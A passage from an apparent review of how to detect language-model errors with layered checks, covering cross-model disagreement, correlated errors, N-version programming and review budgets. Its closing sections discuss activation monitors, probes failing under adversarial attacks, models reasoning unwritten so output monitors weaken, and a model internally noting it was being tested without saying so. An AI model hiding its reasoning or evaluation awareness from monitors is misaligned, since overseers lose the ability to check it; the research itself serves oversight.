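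self-disagreement = 1 − S(A, A)

gap = S(A, A) − S(A, others)

total = self-disagreement + gap = 1 − S(A, others)

Suppose model A and four other models answer the question about sotorasib, whose target is KRAS G12C. For simplicity, two answers have a similarity of 1 if they mean the same thing and 0 otherwise.

| Answers | Self-disagreement | Gap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A always says G12D; one of the four others agrees | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
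| A always says G12D; all four others agree | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A always says G12C; all four others agree | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All five models say G12C half the time and G12D half the time | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

In the first row, repeated sampling gives no warning, but comparing A's answers with those of the other models reveals the problem. In the second, every model makes the same error, so the scores are identical to those for the right answer in the third. The gap is a poor signal by itself because it is zero when all the models are equally unsure, as in the last row. The total avoids this problem because A's similarity to itself cancels out, so the total depends only on how far A's answers differ from those of the other models.

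Hamidieh and colleagues tested the method on five post-trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different developer. The ten tasks covered question answering, mathematics, translation and summarisation, with 100 prompts each. For a fair comparison, they calculated self-disagreement from ten samples of one model and the total from two samples of each of the five. These are AUROC values for some of the tasks, averaged over the five models:

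| Task | Self-disagreement | Gap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA (conversations about a passage) | 0.659 | 0.774 | 0.800 |
| HotpotQA | 0.582 | 0.654 | 0.733 |
| TriviaQA | 0.774 | 0.600 | 0.817 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 0.617 | 0.529 | 0.651 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.533 | 0.541 | 0.557 |

The total did better than self-disagreement on average in all ten tasks. The gain on CoQA is imprecise because each model made only three to seven errors there. The gain on HotpotQA is based on 29 to 42 errors per model. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, the total barely helped. Hamidieh and colleagues suggest this is because its questions have many valid answers, but misconceptions shared by all five models would have the same effect.

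Disagreement with other models can also make a correct answer look uncertain when the others are wrong. On the mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 was the most accurate of the five models, but its AUROC fell from 0.727 with self-disagreement to 0.626 with the total.

To test the method on confident errors, the researchers pooled all the tasks and kept the 5% of answers with the lowest self-disagreement. Among these, wrong answers had a clearly larger gap than right ones, which is direct evidence that other models can expose errors that one model repeats. However, the researchers report the difference only as a plot, so it's unclear what share of these errors a threshold would catch or how many correct answers it would flag.

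A second model can also be used to check an answer without generating its own, which takes less compute. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) calculated the perplexity of the first model's answer from a second model's token probabilities. On MMLU, this perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the entropy of the answering model's own predictions. But when Llama-3-8B answered TriviaQA questions with a supporting passage, its own perplexity had an AUROC of 0.885, compared with 0.772 for the perplexity calculated by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

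### How often models agree on a wrong answer

Both methods work best if models tend to agree when they are right and differ when they are wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether models differ when they are wrong, using multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards (*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*). For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions both got wrong.

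On the HuggingFace leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, they agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

This chance level is too low a baseline for independent errors, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. Two models that learned from entirely separate sources might still choose the same one. Errors in the answer key would also raise the agreement, since two models that both gave a correct answer the key marks wrong would count as making the same mistake.

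Comparing two models' answers misses an error only when both give the same wrong answer, so how often both are wrong also matters for oversight. If the second model is wrong on 60% of the first model's errors and repeats the same answer in 60% of those cases, the comparison misses 36% of the first model's errors.

More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, agreement was 2.2 percentage points higher when two models came from the same company, after adjusting for accuracy. It was about 5.5 points higher for each standard deviation increase in one model's accuracy. On HuggingFace, the same-company difference was larger (6.6 points) and the accuracy difference was smaller (about 1.4 points).

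Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that uses the probability each model gives to every option. The observed agreement, c_obs, is the chance that two models would pick the same option if each drew one according to its probabilities. The agreement expected from independent models is:

c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (k − 1)

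Here p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities the two models give to the right option, and k is the number of options. The similarity score is the excess agreement as a share of the most there could be:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

If there are four options and both models give the right one an average probability of 0.7, c_exp is 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52. An observed agreement of 0.70 then gives κ = 0.18 / 0.48 = 0.375.

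Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity, measured by κ, rose strongly with accuracy. Since κ also counts agreement on right answers, it can rise because all models find the same questions easy. They checked for this and found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty probably explains little of the trend.

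Judge models also favour models that resemble them. Goel and colleagues found this in all nine judges they tested, even after adjusting for accuracy. When a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model graded free-text answers without a reference, it marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

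Multiple-choice questions limit how many ways models can differ, but their errors also overlap when they can answer with any number. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates. The average correlation between pairs of models' errors was 0.83, or about 0.65 with methods less sensitive to extreme values. Removing the 5.5% of questions with a suspect answer key made little difference to the shared error.

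Newer models still fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on competition mathematics. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%, while a statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.3%. The 67 models did not necessarily give the same wrong answer, so comparing their answers could still have flagged some of these problems.

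### Choosing a model from another developer

An obvious remedy is to choose a second model as different as possible from the first. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 open models of 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. Each model judged the same true and false claims, and the researchers measured how often two models both accepted a false one. If the models wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is:

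p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims and the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.36. Both models then accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time, which is the 4% expected if their errors were independent plus 5.8% from the correlation. Replacing one with a model from another family that lowers ρ to 0.26 reduces the joint rate to 8.2%. But if the replacement accepts 25% of false claims, the joint rate is 9.5%, and most of the benefit is lost.

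The measured benefit was similarly small. With one kind of activation probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 and the joint rate from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but the joint rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. When the researchers left out families that happened to contain only less accurate models, the second probe's joint rate was 8.4% for both same-family and different-family pairs.

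Choosing models by their measured behaviour may help slightly more than choosing by developer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) selected groups of five models that seemed likely to fail on different questions. Their majority votes gave 14.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 15.4 for similar groups answering the same number of questions.

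### Confident errors shared by GPT and Claude

Most of these studies count all errors, whether or not the model was confident. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examines errors that models repeat. In this audit, 53 participants in a graduate computer science course sampled three sizes of GPT-4.1, drawing 50 samples for each question they were assigned. The 265,000 samples covered 394 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option graduate-level science questions, and AIME, a mathematics competition.

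On GPQA, GPT-4.1 was more consistent than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini but not more accurate. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of samples for 77% of the results, and 48% of those answers were wrong. GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement on 62% of results, and 36% of those answers were wrong.

Some of this consistency comes from the position of the options. When Ding shuffled them, GPT-4.1's most common answer kept the same content for only 56% of questions. Two models that tend to pick the same letters could therefore agree for reasons unrelated to the science.

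Ding then compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 of the GPQA questions. The expected rate in the table accounts for each model's preference for certain answer letters, unlike a baseline that assumes random choice.

| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Observed rate | Expected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 | 67% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 | 71% | 38% |
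| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 | 50% | 27% |

Both companies' models usually gave these shared wrong answers consistently across samples. GPT-4.1 got about half of the GPQA questions wrong in the audit. At that rate, it would get about 23 of these 46 wrong. Comparing its answers with Haiku's or Sonnet's would then miss about two-fifths of its errors, and comparing them with Opus's would miss about a quarter. These figures are rough because the sample is small, and the result for Opus could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Ding also notes that a few GPQA questions may be ambiguous or have the wrong answer marked as correct.

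This is the most direct evidence that models from different companies make some of the same confident errors. It also suggests that a second model can expose more than half of a model's confident errors, at least on hard multiple-choice science questions.

### Reading an answer through another model's activations

A second model's activations might reveal errors that its answers don't. Gupta and Buscaldi (*External Observers May See More Clearly*, 2026) ran one model's text through another model and trained classifiers on the second model's activations to find the token where each false passage begins. They scored the classifiers by the area under the precision–recall curve, which suits rare events. Random guessing would score 0.005, because only 57 of the 11,914 test tokens began a false passage.

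Activations from the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2, computed on text by Mistral-7B, reached 0.242 with the best classifier, compared with 0.221 for Mistral's own activations. But Mistral's activations did better with the two simplest classifiers, and each result comes from a single training run. A difference of 0.02 with 57 cases is too small to show that the outside model is better.

The result fits Ashuach and colleagues' finding that another model's activations predict a model's errors about as well as its own do. Much of what probes detect may therefore be features of the question and answer that any capable model can recognize. If so, probes on two different models may also miss many of the same errors.

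Gorbett and colleagues found that two models' probes both accepted the same 9.1% of false claims, compared with 13.3% for the models' own yes-or-no verdicts. The probes shared fewer errors because they were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as those of the verdicts (0.28 against 0.25), and a second probe disagreed with only about 40% of the more accurate probe's errors.

They also trained a classifier to find false claims among those that both probes had accepted. It had an AUROC of 0.82 on familiar datasets, but using both models' activations worked no better than using the better model's alone. On new datasets, the AUROC was 0.64 to 0.66.

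### Documents, calculation and people

A check that doesn't depend on what models learned in training could catch errors that all the models share. There is much less evidence that such checks work than that models' errors overlap.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% right, less than the best single model's 90.5%. The paper concludes that reliability must come from better models or from grounding answers in sources. Retrieving documents is the usual suggestion for factual questions, but the paper bases its conclusion on the failure of voting, not on a measured benefit from retrieval.

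Giving a model the source document doesn't prevent every error, because the model can misread it. In Wang's experiment, the models had the relevant company filing but still gave the same wrong answer in every sample on some questions, often after leaving out a figure that the calculation needed. Something other than the original model would have to compare the answer with the document to catch such errors.

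Redoing the arithmetic with a program could also catch some of those repeated errors, since in many of them the model had the right figures but reached the wrong result. This would catch arithmetic slips, but not a wrong formula if the model used the same formula in the program.

Running code is a clearer example of an independent check. For 7.9% of the tasks in Chen's coding test, no model wrote a correct program, but running the programs still revealed the failures. The benchmark supplied the tests, however. A model that writes its own tests may base both the program and the tests on the same misunderstanding.

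Checking whether models contradict themselves can also reveal some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about a claim and its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". After they corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, two models that accepted the same false claim had also both accepted its opposite in 30% to 78% of cases, depending on the dataset. This check can't catch models that accept the false claim and reject the true one.

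People learn partly from experience outside the text that models train on, so their errors may overlap less with a model's errors than another model's would. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The errors of each pair of models correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, while the paper cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

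The comparison is rough because the human figures come from earlier research. An unexpected event also makes all forecasters wrong in the same direction, so the correlation depends on the questions. The figures compare people with people and models with models, so they don't measure how often a person and a model would miss the same error. They also don't cover people reviewing an answer a model has already written, which is the usual task in human oversight.

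## What shared misses mean for layered oversight

Layered oversight means checking answers with several signals or reviewers in turn, so that one may catch what another missed. The layers might be a token-probability threshold, an activation probe, a second model and a person. If three layers each miss a third of a model's errors, and their misses are independent, only one error in 27 gets past all of them.

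This argument depends on three assumptions: each layer catches a large share of errors, the layers' misses are independent, and the combined false alarms are few enough to handle.

The assumption about catch rates often holds for short factual questions. In Chauhan's TriviaQA test, for example, sampling and P(True) each caught about 70% of Llama-3-8B's errors. The assumption is less reliable elsewhere. In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) split long answers from Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini into separate claims and scored each one. The signals ranked these claims noticeably less well than they ranked short answers. Even a layer that catches most errors overall may catch few of the confident ones.

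### Independently written programs that failed together

In N-version programming, separate teams each write a version of the same program, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority output. Decades ago, software engineers calculated the reliability of such systems by assuming that the versions would fail independently.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this assumption. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the task. The programs had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared their outputs with a trusted reference program's.

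Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the tests, compared with about 126 expected if the programs had failed independently. On two of the tests, eight programs failed.

Programs from different universities also failed together, so shared teaching doesn't explain the overlap. One program from Virginia failed 2,297 tests and one from California failed 936. Both failed on 325 of the same tests, when about two would be expected if their failures were independent.

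About half of the faults in the code involved two or more programs. For example, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one programmer tested for an angle of zero but forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also means a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder, so different people get them wrong. They also suggest that ordinary testing may remove unusual mistakes and leave the common ones.

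Adding a second program still greatly reduced the risk. On average, calculated from the published counts, a single program failed 702 times in the million tests, and a pair of programs failed together 13 times. If the programs had failed independently, a pair would have failed together 0.4 times on average. The remaining risk was about 36 times as high as independence would predict. Comparing outputs would also have revealed some of the joint failures, because two programs can fail on the same test with different outputs.

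Knight and Leveson limit their conclusion to this application, and the programs were only 327 to 1,004 lines long. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* responds to supporters of N-version programming who criticised the study. There is more reason to expect shared failures among error signals than among the programs, because the students wrote separate code, while token probabilities, repeated samples and activations all come from one network.

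### Why difficulty produces shared misses

Programs can fail together even if their authors never influence each other. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain this mathematically. Let θ(x) be the chance that a program fails on input x, if we pick the program at random from all those that such programmers might write. Two independently written programs both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives:

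P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The term (E[θ])² is the usual prediction if failures are independent. The variance of θ measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, the programs fail together more often than predicted.

The same formula applies to oversight if x is an error and θ(x) is the chance that a layer misses it. With the illustrative numbers used earlier for strong and weak associations, each layer misses 90% of the hardest 30% of errors and 10% of the rest, or 34% overall. The variance of θ(x) is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.8² = 0.134. Two layers jointly miss 0.116 + 0.134 = 25% of the errors, compared with the 11.6% expected if their misses were independent.

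Layers of different kinds can do better. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends the model to programs developed by different methods and shows that this makes joint failure less likely. With two methods A and B, the formula becomes:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is negative if the cases that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. Suppose layer B misses 10% of the errors that are hard for A and 44% of the rest. It still misses 34% overall, but the pair now misses only 5.8%. Two layers can therefore do better than independent ones, but the misses overlap in most pairs of signals for which researchers have published joint results.

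### What each added layer buys

Now suppose the model gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and the system has more layers of the original kind. Each layer flags 5% of the correct answers, independently of the others, and the system stops any answer that at least one layer flags.

| Layers | Errors missed if independent | Errors actually missed | New errors caught | New false alarms | Share of new flags that are errors |
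|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 34 | 66 | 45 | 59% |
| 2 | 11.6 | 25 | 9 | 43 | 17% |
| 3 | 3.9 | 21.9 | 3.1 | 41 | 7% |
| 4 | 1.3 | 19.7 | 2.2 | 39 | 6% |

The first layer catches most of the easy errors, so the errors left for later layers are mostly hard ones. Each later layer still adds almost as many new false alarms as the one before, and three layers together flag 14.3% of the correct answers. At the fourth layer, a reviewer would check about 18 new flags to find one error, compared with about 36 answers if they picked at random from those that had passed the first three.

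Whether this is practical for reviewers depends on how common errors are. When problems are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false flags than correct ones. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Anthropic's Claude models assess the safety of each conversation after replying. With Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, at a false-positive rate of 1%. At those rates, if one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, a million conversations would produce about 780 correct flags and 9,990 false ones. Three independent layers, each with the same false-positive rate, would together produce nearly 30,000 false flags.

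### Rules for combining the layers

Stopping an answer when any layer flags it works best if stopping is safe and causes little disruption. Knight and Leveson describe two systems of this kind. The Airbus A310 ran two programs to control its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if their outputs differed too much, because the crew could still land safely without it. Swedish State Railways turned signals red when two programs gave different outputs. A system that uses a language model can withhold the answer or pass it to a person.

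Other rules trade misses against false alarms differently. These are the results for the same illustrative layers:

| Rule | Errors missed | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | 34% | 5% |
| Any of three layers | 22% | 14.3% |
| At least two of three | 31% | 0.7% |
| All three | 49% | 0.01% |
| One layer with a looser threshold | 25% | 14.3% |

The last row assumes that the layer's scores follow normal distributions with equal spread for correct answers, easy errors and hard errors. It shows that the extra layers add little in this example. At the same false-alarm rate, three layers catch 78% of the errors, and one layer with a looser threshold catches 75%.

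Requiring two flags catches only 2.8% of the hard errors, compared with 10% for a single layer, even though it greatly reduces false alarms and misses slightly fewer errors overall. Voting reinforces whatever judgment most layers tend to make, including a wrong one. For this reason, Eckhardt and Lee give a condition under which several programs are better than one. The false-alarm rate also stays low only if the layers raise false alarms on different correct answers, which a developer would have to check.

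A developer can also combine the scores instead of counting flags. Bakman and colleagues combined 19 signals on TriviaQA and on grade-school mathematics, using 100 questions to put the scores on a common scale. They measured how well each method ranked answers for rejection, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Trivia, Llama-3-8B | Trivia, GPT-4o-mini | Mathematics, Llama-3-8B | Mathematics, GPT-4o-mini |
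|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single signal | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Maximum of the raw scores | 0.09 | 0.66 | −0.02 | 0.49 |
| Average after normalisation | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Linear model on calibrated scores | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

The raw scores combine badly because they have different scales, so the signal with the largest numbers dominates. The linear model matched or beat the best single signal every time, but by at most 0.04. Such a small gain from 18 more signals is consistent with the signals carrying mostly the same information. The best single signal is a demanding baseline, though, because a developer would not know in advance which of the 19 it was.

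### Stages and review budgets

Running every layer on every answer can take too much compute, so many designs work in stages. Which answers go on to the second stage matters a great deal.

If the first layer sends only the answers it flags to a second layer for a final decision, the second layer has to check just 111 of the 1,000 answers in the example. But it never checks the errors that the first layer fails to flag, and the two layers together miss 43% of the errors. If the second layer instead checks the answers that the first one passed, the misses fall to 25%, but it has to check 889 answers. Escalating only the answers that look doubtful saves money, but it skips the confident errors, which most need a second check.

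The better arrangement is practical when the second layer takes little compute. A developer with access to activations can run a probe on every answer. People can't review every answer, so they need a ranking to decide which ones to check. In the example, the three layers flag 206 answers, which is too many if the reviewers can check only 100.

On financial questions, the split chosen for Wang's staged policy gave 80% of the budget to the output-level signals, so the policy caught fewer of the errors that Llama-3.1-8B repeated in every sample than the probe alone did. A policy tuned to catch the most errors will favour those that are easy to detect. If confident errors do more harm, the developer should give them more weight when choosing the split, or reserve part of the budget for them.

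Wang's results for Qwen3-8B suggest what such a reserve might find. When the answers that matched in all eight samples were ranked by the probe's risk score, 79% of the riskiest 5% were wrong. Reviewing that 5% would catch 17% of the unanimous errors, and reviewing the riskiest 30% would catch 60%. However, finding the unanimous answers takes eight extra samples per question, and the probe was trained on other questions from the same dataset.

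### Choosing and auditing a new layer

A new layer is useful to the extent that it catches errors the existing layers miss. In the example, 21.9 errors remain after three layers. A fourth layer of the same kind catches 66% of errors when tested alone, but only 2.2 of the remaining ones. A layer that catches only 30% of errors, but catches hard and easy ones at the same rate, would catch 6.6 of them, so choosing by overall accuracy would mean choosing the less useful layer.

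To measure this, a developer has to grade a random sample of the answers that every layer passed. This is slow because most of those answers are right. In the example, 2.8% are wrong, so the developer would have to grade about 3,600 answers to find 100 errors. The sample has to be random because choosing answers by one of the signals would bias the result for or against that signal.

The grades must also come from something outside the layers, such as a source document, a calculation or an expert. Knight and Leveson describe a proposal to test safety software by comparing the outputs of two versions and treating agreement as proof that both were right. This test can't reveal a fault that makes both versions produce the same wrong output.

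Comparing a new layer with an old one has a similar limit. The 78% that Zhang and colleagues report measures agreement with a stronger classifier, which helps show that a method needing fewer resources can reproduce much of the classifier's output. But a layer that agreed with the classifier perfectly would catch nothing the classifier missed. They also report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified, which is better evidence for adding it as a layer.

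Even a careful audit cannot support a claim of near-perfect safety. If a developer finds no joint misses in 300 errors, the true joint miss rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 errors with no joint misses. Butler and Finelli make this argument about N-version programming in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems require, and that the subjective arguments for independence are too weak to replace experiments.

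### Withholding answers where every layer fails

When the signals miss the same errors, the best response is sometimes to have the model stop answering that type of question. The unanswerable questions in Chauhan's study may be one such type, because nearly all the signals ranked GPT-4o's replies to them no better than chance. Lowering the flagging thresholds for these questions would mostly flag more answers at random.

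Suppose that 27 of the 30 hard errors in the example come from one type of question, which accounts for 100 of the 1,000 answers, and that the other 73 answers of this type are right. Three layers miss about 20 of the 27 errors. Withholding all answers of this type would stop those 20, but it would also block about 63 correct answers that the three layers would have let through. A fourth layer would stop two errors across all types and flag 39 correct answers, so withholding prevents far more errors for each correct answer lost.

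This only works if the hard errors cluster in types that the system can recognise before it answers, for example by topic or format. The developer also needs enough graded answers of each type to find the clusters. If no type stands out, the system has to withhold answers by score, and a strict target can force it to withhold nearly everything. Phillips and colleagues found that adding a correctness probe eased this problem for one model on biomedical questions.

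### Retraining, new tasks and hostile inputs

A developer measures overlap on one model and one set of questions, and it can change when either does.

If a developer uses a layer's flags to find errors and retrains the model until those errors disappear, the remaining errors are the ones the layer missed. In the example, 27 of the 34 errors that pass one layer are hard, so the same layer would then miss 74% of the remaining errors instead of 34%, even though the model makes fewer errors overall. Knight and Leveson suggested that testing leaves common faults behind in the same way. Retraining also changes the activations, so a probe fitted to the old model may no longer work on the new one.

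A new task can contain a larger share of hard errors. If that share rises from 30% to 60%, two unchanged layers jointly miss 49% of the errors instead of 25%. The thresholds may also stop working as planned. Bakman and colleagues set thresholds to catch a chosen share of errors on one dataset, then measured the share they caught on TriviaQA. The table gives the average gap for Llama-3-8B, in percentage points:

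| Signal | Thresholds from TriviaQA | From Natural Questions | From mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 3.0 | 9.3 | 10.3 |
| Semantic entropy | 3.5 | 6.5 | 7.3 |
| P(True) | 3.5 | 8.7 | 25.5 |
| Stated confidence | 17.2 | 18.2 | 28.0 |
| Azaria and Mitchell's probe | 4.6 | 2.9 | 14.2 |

The signals drift by different amounts between tasks, so a pair that was well balanced on one task may not be on another. One layer might flag far too much while the other misses most errors.

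A joint miss rate is an average over the questions in a test, but an attacker who wants an error to get through can look for questions that produce hard errors. In the example, four layers miss 20% of ordinary errors and 66% of hard ones, so 66% is the better guide to what an attacker could achieve.

Hostile inputs can also affect some signals more than others. When Bakman and colleagues added a prompt designed to disrupt the signals, those based on token probabilities lost the most accuracy on GPT-4o-mini, while those based on consistency lost less. In *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) studied three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters that used tools for tasks such as banking and travel booking. They trained probes on ordinary sessions to detect wrong tool calls, then tested them under three kinds of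 attack.

For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.695 in ordinary sessions to 0.431 under one of the attacks, where it tended to rate wrong actions as safer than right ones. Three output-level signals scored between 0.73 and 0.76 under the same attack. A probe that works on ordinary inputs can therefore fail on hostile ones while output-level signals keep working, which is a reason to keep those signals even where the probe usually does better. The differences were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests in only this one of the 12 combinations of model and condition, so the result doesn't show that attacks generally defeat probes.

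### Activation-based monitors in production

Wang notes that deployed safety systems already use activation probes to screen conversations. These systems look for misuse or misaligned behaviour rather than factual errors, so their performance is weak evidence of how well probes would catch wrong answers. But both uses raise the question of whether activations reveal problems that are not visible in the outputs.

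*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says Anthropic considers such monitors increasingly urgent because many existing monitors read a model's outputs and written reasoning, and these may become less effective as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If every layer of oversight is output-based, all of them could therefore weaken at once.

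One alternative is to translate activations into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains two copies of a model to do this. The first describes an activation in words, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model internally represented that it was being tested but its output did not mention this.

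The training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward faithful descriptions, so a plausible description can still be wrong. The method may also be less useful for factual errors, because if a model has learned a falsehood, an accurate description of its activations might repeat it.
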